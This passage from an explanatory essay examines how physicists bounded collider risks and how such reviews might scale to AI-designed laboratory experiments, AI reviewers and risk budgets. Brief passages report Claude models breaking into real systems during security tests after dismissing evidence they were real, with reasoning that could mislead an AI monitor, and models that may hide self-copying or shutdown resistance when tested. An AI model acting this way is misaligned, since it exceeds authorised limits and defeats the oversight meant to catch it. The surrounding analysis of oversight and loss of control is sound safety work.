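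At p = 1% this is about 69 runs. At 2% it is 34, which is close to the 35 releases in Häggström's warning. At 90% it is less than one.

### Loss of control without an agreed number

Legal texts that address loss of control include California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). But there is still no accepted probability that it will happen. Tegmark helped to write the first *Singapore Consensus* in 2025, yet the 2026 edition's section on loss of control gives no figure and calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

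Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as loss of control. Singapore AISI includes cases in which people gradually hand over power without any AI system fighting for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a narrower definition, in which a system breaks its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) return to the question of what control means. The RHIC committee, by contrast, could define a strangelet exactly, even though it did not know whether strangelets existed.

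Published forecasts also differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a forecast it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, and an expert forecast of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The bounds on strangelet risk at RHIC varied much more. But each bound came with a stated assumption that critics could challenge, such as which collisions on the Moon count, while a forecast based on overall judgement gives them less to challenge.

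Tegmark is still right that developers should have to show their reasoning. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian. A company that published its own version of the oversight calculation would at least show the assumptions behind its confidence. But people might trust a figure as uncertain as 90%, or a reassuring 0.1% from a company with a product to sell, as much as they should trust a physical bound.

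The Institute for Security and Technology proposes watching for signs of trouble, using a warning method that intelligence agencies developed. Plaga similarly advised raising the LHC's energy in steps and checking the data before each increase. This approach suits a hazard that nobody can bound, provided that the early signs are visible and leave time to act. Singapore AISI lists some candidate signs that researchers can already measure, including whether a model can copy itself or resists being shut down, though a model that recognises the test could hide them.

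### Safe experiments with dangerous results

All of these arguments concern what happens while an experiment runs, not what people might do with its result. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann exposed a little uranium to neutrons on a laboratory bench in Berlin and found signs that the nucleus had split. A safety review would rightly have cleared the experiment because it endangered nobody outside the room, but within seven years the discovery had led to the atomic bomb.

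*AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a recent example, in which Anthropic and OpenAI separately used AI to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Searching for such a weakness involves only mathematics and computing, and any danger comes from other people learning how to exploit it.

Nielsen thinks this problem is more basic than the risk that an AI system escapes control. He argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature is "intrinsically dual use", meaning people can use it for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. In biology, knowledge that helps make a treatment safer can often help make a virus more dangerous. He most fears a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity, and he thinks advanced AI might find one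 because it could search ten or a hundred times faster than people have.

He therefore models his remedy on fire safety. He compares making an AI system refuse dangerous requests to making matches safe, whereas societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and inspections. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014. Defences on that scale take years to build, and discoveries may come much faster.

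Nielsen argues persuasively that a safe experiment can have a dangerous result, but he gives no way to tell how often this happens. He admits that his graphs of rising danger are heuristic and that people with different backgrounds disagree about whether recipes for ruin exist. His argument alone could count against almost any research, since nobody can prove that a discovery will never be misused. A reviewer needs a more specific argument, just as the German constitutional court wanted a coherent account of how the LHC could do harm. Nobody could describe a plausible route from a better gravitational-wave detector to mass casualties, but the route from research on how viruses spread is easy to see.

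None of the physics arguments can bound the risk that people will misuse an experiment's result, because the harm depends on who learns the result and what they decide to do. Cosmic rays have repeated the LHC's collisions many times, which is evidence that the collisions are safe but not evidence about what people might do with published findings. Before the experiment runs, the reviewer has to ask what the most dangerous plausible result would be and who would see it.

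A laboratory can usually publish its argument that an experiment is safe to run, but it may have good reason to withhold the result, which may conflict with the case for openness. *Which Future?* began as a talk, and Nielsen similarly cut a section on specific pandemic agents from the published text, even though all of the material was already public.

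## Reviewing thousands of AI-designed experiments

AI systems now design far too many experiments for each one to get a review like RHIC's.

### How many experiments AI systems design

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe one of the best-documented campaigns in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a software-controlled laboratory in Boston, owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and gave the model the goal of making protein production cheaper. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture extracted from cells, without growing living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes, or about 160 a day. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*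 (2026) puts the count at more than 36,000. People in the laboratory mostly prepared ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.

Other laboratories work at a similar pace. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, completes rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes an automated system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and a Carnegie Mellon University facility with more than 80 major instruments run by shared software. In September 2026 Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory, where its Claude models will control robots, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026).

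The totals depend heavily on what counts as one experiment. According to Anthropic, the company Manifold Bio tests millions of candidate drug molecules at once in a living body, and it used Anthropic's research software to nominate the targets for its latest experiments. A test like this could count as one AI-designed experiment or as millions.

Testing in much of biology is still slow. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, but testing such designs in the laboratory still takes weeks. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal", because each biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. At the A-Lab, people still decide what to test next.

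Even so, the physicists' pace would be far too slow for these numbers. The RHIC review took four people less than three months, or at most one person-year. At one person-year each, separate reviews of GPT-5's 29,527 recipes would occupy all of the nearly 9,000 physicists involved in CERN's experiments for more than three years.

### Sharing a risk budget

A risk budget sets a total probability of catastrophe for a whole programme and divides it among the experiments. Suppose a country allows a total of 10⁻⁶ for 100,000 AI-designed experiments. If all of them get equal shares, each one is allowed

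10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁻¹¹

Now suppose each experiment has its own safety argument, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ if it is. Even if the risk is zero whenever the argument is sound, the total comes to about

10⁵ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴

which is a hundred times the budget. For 8 billion people, the budget allows 8,000 expected deaths, and the programme would reach 800,000.

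These figures are illustrative. The error rates reported in *Probing the Improbable* give some support for the 1 in 1,000, but the 10⁻⁶ for an unsound argument is a guess. To get back within budget, reviewers would have to make one of these two numbers a hundred times smaller.

A good safety record cannot show that an experiment is within its share. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a small number of demonstrations in automated laboratories cannot estimate rare hazards. Even if none of GPT-5's 29,527 recipes caused an accident, that record would show only, at 95% confidence, that the chance of an accident per recipe is below about 1 in 10,000, a limit ten million times the share of 10⁻¹¹.

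Equal shares are also wasteful. Suppose somebody can describe a route to catastrophe for only 100 of the 100,000 experiments. At 10⁻⁹ each, those 100 use 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the budget, leaving the rest for the other 99,900, whose main safety argument is that nobody knows of a mechanism. The programme might then fit its budget, but only if somebody can identify the right 100.

Someone also has to be responsible for the total budget, because if two countries each allow themselves 10⁻⁶, the world's total is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If AI systems design ten times as many experiments the following year, either each experiment's share has to shrink tenfold or the total has to grow.

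### One argument for a whole class

Ellis and colleagues could cover some 10¹⁷ LHC collisions per detector in a single review because every collision would stay within the machine's limits of 7 TeV per proton and about 2.8 TeV for each proton or neutron in a lead nucleus. A class-level argument like this one clears every experiment within stated limits.

If a reviewer can identify the most dangerous experiment in a class, an argument that shows it is safe will also cover the others. The LHC reviewers used this shortcut too. The 2003 review had examined strangelets in collisions between heavy nuclei, and Ellis and colleagues noted that its conclusions apply with equal or greater force to collisions between protons.

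GPT-5's 29,527 protein recipes are easy to clear because a few facts rule out a catastrophe from any of them. The reactions contain no living cells, so they cannot multiply. They all make the same fluorescent protein, a standard laboratory marker. Each reaction was 20 millionths of a litre, so even if every well on all 480 plates had held one, the whole campaign would have used less than four litres.

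However, the class of experiments changed during the project. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and the team bought the ones that were commercially available. Those that ended up in the best recipes, such as glucose, look harmless. But the original argument doesn't cover new ingredients, so someone should check whether it still holds before the robots use one.

Sharing an argument among experiments does not by itself reduce the expected risk. The table uses the illustrative numbers from the risk budget and divides the 100,000 experiments among different numbers of arguments.

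| Number of arguments | Experiments under each | Expected number of unsound arguments | Risk of catastrophe from each unsound argument | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | About 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.5% | About 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.001 | About 10% | About 10⁻⁴ |

If each experiment has its own safety argument, about 100 of the arguments are unsound, but each puts only one experiment at risk. A single argument covering all the experiments probably has no flaw, but any flaw would affect every experiment. RHIC's first safety report had this weakness, since its mistaken idea of a comfortable margin applied to every collision the machine would make.

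Sharing helps because reviewers can check each argument more thoroughly. A hundred reviewers working for a year have about 180,000 hours, which is less than two hours for each of 100,000 experiments but five person-years for each of 20 classes, at least five times what the RHIC committee spent. If each reviewer independently finds 30% of errors, thirteen reviewers will miss about 1% of them. That would cut the chance of an unsound argument from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and bring the total risk to 10⁻⁶, exactly the budget. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the improvement would be smaller.

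The table treats each experiment under an unsound argument as an independent risk, which is often too pessimistic. Every gold collision at RHIC depended on the same unknown facts about strangelets. If the 10⁻⁶ is the chance that one such fact makes the whole class dangerous, the total risk for the class is about 10⁻⁹, however many experiments it includes. The risk doesn't grow with each experiment because the experiments are physically alike, and this benefit would remain even if the reviewers wrote a separate argument for each one.

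Laboratories can limit the damage from a flawed argument by running a small share of the experiments in each class first and checking for anything unexpected. They also need a way to suspend a whole class at once. A laboratory running 160 experiments a day would run nearly 5,000 more if it took a month to act on a newly discovered flaw.

### Three screening questions

Most AI-designed experiments do not need the kind of review that colliders get. Nobody can describe how a new battery material or a cheaper way to make a protein would end the world, and existing safety measures already address the ordinary hazards of such work. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes one such hazard, in which the metal parts of machines that seal sample plates can stay hot enough to burn someone after use. Reviewing every experiment would also take the few qualified reviewers away from the experiments that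 need them.

Screening is a quick check that decides which experiments get a full review. Three questions cover most of what made the physics cases worrying.

1. **Does the experiment go beyond what happens in nature or what people have already done?** The reviewer has to compare combinations of conditions as well as single quantities. RHIC's energy was nothing new in nature, but heavy nuclei colliding head-on, with slow debris, were very rare.
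2. **Could the effect spread by itself?** A microbe can spread, and so can software that copies itself. A chemical spill is limited by the amount of the chemical.
3. **Could people reverse it?** A laboratory can switch off a laser, but it cannot recall a virus. Some harms fall in between, such as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, which persists long after production stops.

The second question should count the most. A natural plague would easily pass the first question because plagues have happened before, but it would still be a catastrophe. An experiment that could spread by itself therefore needs a full review unless a class-level argument already covers it. If reviewers don't know whether an experiment could spread, they should assume it could.

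| Experiment | Beyond nature or earlier work? | Could it spread by itself? | Reversible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's protein recipes | Only as new mixtures of known ingredients | No | Yes | Clear as a class |
| Gold collisions at RHIC | In some respects | Yes, if dangerous strangelets exist | No | Full review |
| A virus altered to infect new hosts | Often | Yes | No | Full review |
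| A highly capable AI agent with internet access | Often | Possibly | Perhaps not | Full review |

The three questions would also have flagged the heavy-ion experiments that ran before RHIC without a strangelet review. The questions do not cover how other people might use a result, which needs a separate check.

### Missed cases and false alarms

When dangerous experiments are rare, even an accurate screen will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 experiments need a full review, and a screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will miss one of the 10 and flag the other 9, along with about 1,000 harmless experiments, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged experiments will need the review. If each review takes a person-year, as at RHIC, the laboratories will need about 1,000 person-years to find those 9.

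A second, more careful screen makes the workload manageable. Suppose someone spends a day on each flagged experiment and has the same error rates as the first screen. About 8 of the 9 harmful experiments will go on to a full review, along with 10 harmless ones. The total effort falls to about 23 person-years, but the number of harmful experiments missed rises from one to about two.

Those two could matter more than everything else in the programme. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk is nearly 200 times the risk budget.

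Suppose a more sensitive first screen catches 99% of the dangerous experiments but wrongly flags 5% of the others. After the same second look, reviewers would miss about one dangerous experiment instead of two, and the total effort would rise to about 82 person-years. That is a small effort if the extra experiment caught would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, which is 800,000 expected deaths. But the first screen would flag more than 500 harmless experiments for every dangerous one, and people who see that many false alarms may stop looking carefully.

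It is also hard to measure how often a screen fails. Google researchers tested the safety filter of Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses and experimental protocols, on 1,200 dangerous research goals and about 2,000 safe ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter passed all the checks. If that means no errors at all, the filter could still miss up to 0.25% of dangerous goals and reject up to 0.15% of safe ones (150 in 100,000), at 95% confidence. These are good results, but somebody had already recognised the 1,200 test goals as dangerous, so the test gives little idea of how the filter would handle a danger that nobody has recognised yet.

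### What laboratories check now

Automated laboratories mostly check whether an experiment will run and whether it might hurt someone in the room or damage the equipment. In the GPT-5 campaign, software checked each design before the robots started, including its layout, control samples and ingredient amounts. OpenAI says this was meant to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible but cannot be carried out by robots. OpenAI handles biosecurity separately, under its general policy for dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Mellon facility simulates experiments on a software copy of the laboratory and looks for hazards before running them.

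Several designs for automated laboratories go further:

- *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) turns limits such as container volumes, stirring speeds and forbidden chemical combinations into rules that software enforces before a run.
- *PUDA* (2026) lets an AI agent choose commands from a reviewed list and set their values, but does not let it rewrite the code that controls the machines during an experiment. The agent can also wait for a person's approval before it heats a reactor or applies a voltage.
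- *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) has a researcher approve a campaign and its limits, after which an agent chooses the measurements within them. This is the closest of the three to class-level approval.

Someone has to write these limits down, which is difficult. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that ordinary laboratory safety assumes someone is present to notice when something is wrong, and that an automated laboratory has to replace that person's unwritten knowledge with explicit rules. For example, whether a centrifuge is safe to open may depend on its contents and whether the rotor is sealed, and *Experiment-as-Code Labs* points out that the machine's software usually does not record this. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) adds that a simulation that only checks for colliding robot arms will not find chemical hazards, and that safety should not depend on the AI model refusing a dangerous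 request.

An experiment could pass all of these checks and still produce something that causes harm outside the building. But the same software could enforce the limits of a class-level argument, which people could not do by hand for 160 experiments a day.

### What funders check now

The United States Government (2026) issued its current policy on high-risk life sciences research on 20 July. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research is in this category if it makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or infect new hosts, and could seriously harm society. Researchers who apply for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether their proposal is or might be in this category. If it might be, and an agency is considering funding it, a panel at the researcher's institution helps write a full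 assessment. An independent national body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.

The national body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that a proposal is not a concern. If it picks them at random, at least three-quarters of false statements will go unaudited. The funding agencies are supposed to check the statements too, and researchers who lie can lose federal funding for up to five years.

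The policy's definition of potential danger excludes results that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". That is reasonable for deciding which grants need a national review, but a similar rule in physics would have excluded the strangelet scenario at RHIC, which also fit that description. Reviewers would never see experiments with this kind of risk, so a risk budget would have to account for them some other way.

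The policy treats AI fairly lightly. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but it does not prohibit the design work itself unless certain foreign countries, institutions or people are involved. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy alludes to the risks of AI and sets up a group of officials to monitor developments, but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology.

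The policy also requires reviews of proposals, and a single grant might pay for thousands of experiments that an AI system designs later. Researchers must keep checking their work as it changes, stop at once if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and report it within 24 hours. In an automated laboratory, a person could easily notice such a change too late unless the software also monitors for it. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their panels, so it is too early to say how well the policy works.

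Companies that take no federal money are encouraged, but not required, to follow similar rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity, and that oversight depends on the type of experiment and the organism. No agency can therefore keep a risk budget for American biology, let alone for all AI-designed research.

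### Proposals for better screening

Some proposals focus on the suppliers that experiments depend on. A US government plan described by Hopkins in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* suggests similar rules for laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. The laboratories would check the protocol as well as the DNA, since a dangerous procedure might use harmless-looking materials. As the paper's title suggests, there are fewer of these laboratories than some people claim, which should make the rules easier to introduce.

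A dangerous project can also consist of steps that each look harmless. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a project, from planning to laboratory work. A check on any one tool would then cover only part of the project. *SciTrace* (2026) tries to solve this by keeping a record of warning signs from the first idea to the final paper. A worrying idea leads to closer scrutiny of the experiment, and the last check looks for details in the paper that could help someone misuse the result.

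*SafeScientist* (2025) builds several safeguards into an AI research system, including limits on its tools and an ethics review. It reports a 34.69% improvement in safety, but the text beside that figure still contains the instruction "insert specific metric and value", so it is hard to know what improved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead proposes using a separate AI system that does not act on its own to filter out dangerous experiments before anyone runs them.

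### Recognising something new

All screening depends on recognizing unusual experiments, and even specialists can get this wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials. Sisson recounts that the paper was corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. In a safety review, mistaking a known material for a new one would only raise a false alarm, but the opposite mistake would let an unfamiliar substance through as a familiar one.

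AI-designed experiments are especially difficult to review in biology. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters on biological AI tools are bound to miss new threats, because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar biological design will do. It proposes checking the users instead, with three levels of vetting modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. This could keep dangerous tools away from people with bad intentions, but it would not help when a trustworthy scientist's AI system designs something dangerous by accident.

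Expert opinion about what is possible can also change quickly, as it did between 1999 and 2001 on whether colliders could produce black holes. A screener answering the second question in 1999 would have confidently given the wrong answer.

A safer approach is to flag any experiment that goes beyond limits somebody has already examined. The reviewer can then stop a dangerous experiment without having to recognise the danger. This works well where the limits are easy to measure, such as energy or quantity, but badly for a new genetic sequence, because no simple measurement shows whether an organism carrying it will spread.

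This approach produces more false alarms, but perhaps not too many. In the GPT-5 campaign, reviewers would have had to check each of the 20 or so ingredients the model proposed adding, and any combinations that might react dangerously. The robots could then have mixed nearly 30,000 recipes from the approved ingredients without further review.

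## Using AI to write and check safety arguments

Reviewers would be less scarce if AI systems could do part of their work. The system that designs an experiment might also write the safety argument, and another system might check it. The best AI systems can already do the calculations this requires, but a safety argument contains more than calculations.

### Research calculations in physics

For the test that exposed mistakes in specialists' own solutions, Chandra and colleagues asked those specialists for problems close to current research. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the published literature. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions of spacetime to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to redo the calculation, and the team estimates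 that other experts would have needed several days.

The agents worked without hints and had to give numerical answers, so no AI judge had to interpret them. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, while two models that anyone can download solved 27 and 21. Each agent attempted the set once, so at 95% confidence Astra's true failure rate could be as high as 11%.

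Checking 30 calculations for each of 100,000 experiments would cost less than $9 million, at under $3 a calculation. Reviewing the same experiments the way RHIC was reviewed would take up to 100,000 person-years.

Some of the failures would matter in a safety review. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem without adapting them. Giddings and Mangano accused Plaga of a similar mistake. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible to solve. Safety reviewers should worry about that kind of error, because a finding that something is impossible is usually reassuring.

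The problems were also already specific enough to calculate. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches this stage only after choosing a theory and narrowing a broad question. RHIC's reviewers, for example, first had to decide which collisions on the Moon to count.

### A proof that surprised the experts

AI systems can also find arguments that specialists have missed. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the assumption that no method has a smaller exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude found a method that refutes this assumption. The paper's version has an exponent of 1.9992. The same idea lowers the exponent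 for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

The two computer scientists simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm and worked out further consequences. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, the proof-checking language that Tooby-Smith used to find the false Higgs theorem. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month. So experts may be able to understand an AI system's argument if they have the time and interest to work through it.

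The result also shows the risk of relying on what experts consider impossible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, and many of their colleagues regarded the problem at the centre of the proof as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Because researchers had already linked it to many other problems, one new method overturned many assumptions at once. A safety case can fail in the same way if its arguments all depend on nobody having found a way to do something.

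### Three parts of the 1946 argument

A safety argument has a derivation, a set of physical premises and a list of the ways things could go wrong. Computers can check the derivation almost completely, but they are much less help with the premises and the list.

In the 1946 calculation, the derivation is the comparison of energy gained and lost. Given the formulas for both, a computer-checked proof could show that the loss is larger at every temperature, including those between the values that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out. It could also show how wrong a premise would have to be before the conclusion failed. The energy gained is proportional to the cross section, which they took to be 2 barns, and the lowest safety factor was 1.6. With their other assumptions unchanged, the air is safe as long as the cross section stays below

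1.6 × 2 = 3.2 barns

No proof checker can settle whether the cross-section stays below 3.2 barns, because that is a physical premise. Zucker and Reynolds found the answer using a cyclotron.

An AI system can still help by finding measurements or papers that contradict a premise. The RHIC committee did not cite two papers that predicted long-lived negative strangelets, and a good literature search would probably have found them. The best agents in Chandra and colleagues' test seem to have memorised much of the physics literature, since they solved 46 of the 50 problems without looking anything up.

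The list of mechanisms is the hardest part to check. The 1946 report covers nitrogen reacting with nitrogen, nitrogen reacting with hydrogen, and the reactions that their products might cause. A computer can confirm that each of these reactions dies out, but not that the list is complete. Missing a mechanism can be dangerous, as in the Castle Bravo test, where a proof checker would have approved an otherwise correct calculation of the bomb's yield that left out lithium-7.

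A person also has to check that the computer has proved the right statement. For example, a proof that burning air cannot become a runaway reaction would not rule out harm from a fire that soon stops.

Machine checking removes only part of the chance that a safety argument is wrong. If the calculations have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the model behind them has a 1 in 100 chance, eliminating the calculation errors lowers the total only from about 1.1% to 1%. A computer would have caught the two harmless arithmetic slips in the RHIC review, but not the claim that a 1 in 10,000 bound left a "comfortable margin of error".

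### Being right every time

The parts of an argument that a proof checker cannot handle need a reviewer who is consistently right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on every try.

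Small error rates compound over an argument with many steps. If a reviewer judged each of the 30 or so steps in the supernova argument for RHIC correctly 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, the reviewer would get every step right only 40% of the time.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for a written physics argument, because Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Inconsistent mistakes are also easier to catch. All five of the best models gave at least one right answer in every group, so running a check several times and investigating any disagreement would expose many of their errors. Repetition does not help when a model makes the same mistake every time, and a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes.

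### Different models, the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra overlap. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, some very small. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

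The table applies their formula and those correlations to two reviewers of a safety argument. The miss rates are illustrative.

| Pair of reviewers | Flaws each one misses | Correlation | Flaws both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Halving each reviewer's error rate helps more than choosing reviewers from different companies. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. If each reviewer missed only 2% of flaws but the correlation rose to 0.5, both would miss about 1%. That is better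 than any of the correlated pairs in the table, but the second reviewer would catch only about half of what the first missed.

Larger panels soon stop helping. The panel of nine AI judges that amounted to about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which uses the formula

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

for k judges with an average correlation of φ. On the main task φ was 0.391, which gives 2.2 votes for nine judges and never more than 2.6, however many join. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

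Physics and mathematics have clearer answers, but models still fail together there. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half that rate. On graduate science questions without multiple-choice options, every model in the pool failed the same 12.7%. Newer models should fail on fewer of these questions, but a panel's accuracy is still limited by the questions that all its members fail, because voting cannot recover an answer that none of them gives.

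Shared errors are worse for risk estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Reviewers may ask several models how dangerous an experiment would be if its safety argument failed, but they should not treat agreement among the models as confirmation.

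Reviewers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In a safety review, reviewers could ask a model separately whether hot air gains energy faster than it loses it and whether it loses energy faster than it gains it. This method misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Contradictions in the written answers revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the researchers' tests, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.

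### A proposer that reviews itself

The cheapest option is to have the system that designs an experiment also review it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how that might go. For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the paper's central question. The papers' original authors then graded the results and rejected both.

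The agents had asked AI reviewers for criticism throughout. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and continued with unpromising lines of research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. For safety reviews, the obvious remedy is to let a proposer criticise its own design but have someone else decide whether it has answered the criticism.

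A proposer may also misread evidence that it should stop. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests after discounting evidence that the systems were real. One model's reasoning would have misled an AI monitor into treating the model's environment as simulated.

A separate reviewer should therefore make its own case from the experiment's design and raw data before reading the proposer's. The reviewer would then also be less likely to repeat the proposer's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested models that judged fixed claims, but suggest that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

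### Where people should spend their time

If AI systems check the derivations, people can concentrate on exactly what the computer has proved, which premises nobody has measured and which mechanisms may be missing. People also have to set the acceptable risk and decide whether to go ahead. Unlike many of the physicists at Brookhaven and CERN, an AI reviewer may have no career at stake, but the laboratory that wants the experiment could still choose the model and write its instructions.

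People should also test the AI reviewers by planting flaws in safety arguments. If a pair of reviewers caught all of 300 planted flaws, their joint miss rate for flaws of that kind would be below 1%, at 95% confidence. The test arguments would have to be new, because a model that has memorised the literature could recognise the faults in the RHIC review without being able to find similar ones elsewhere. The planted flaws should include missing mechanisms as well as wrong numbers, since the errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions.

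People disagree about how much of this work they could eventually hand over to AI. An optimist can point to Astra's near-perfect score and broad knowledge. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. Kent found the faults in the RHIC review because he took an interest in it, whereas an AI critic could examine every experiment that closely. The 3SUM proof suggests that AI systems can also think of things experts have overlooked, and finding a missing mechanism requires this. AI is also improving so quickly that the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested are already out of date.

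Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They rely partly on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three helped to write, so the two sources are not independent. The distinction still fits safety reviews well, because a computer could confirm the 3SUM proof, but no similar check can confirm that a reviewer has thought of every way an experiment could cause a disaster.

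For now, the sceptics have the better case on whether an AI system could certify an experiment as safe, but their case against using AI to look for dangers is weaker. If an AI critic proposes a new mechanism for harm, physicists can check it, as they checked Teller's idea that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence of safety, as it would be from a human critic.

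AI systems could also look for arguments that do not need a complete list of mechanisms, such as the one based on the small amount of energy in Urania's detectors.
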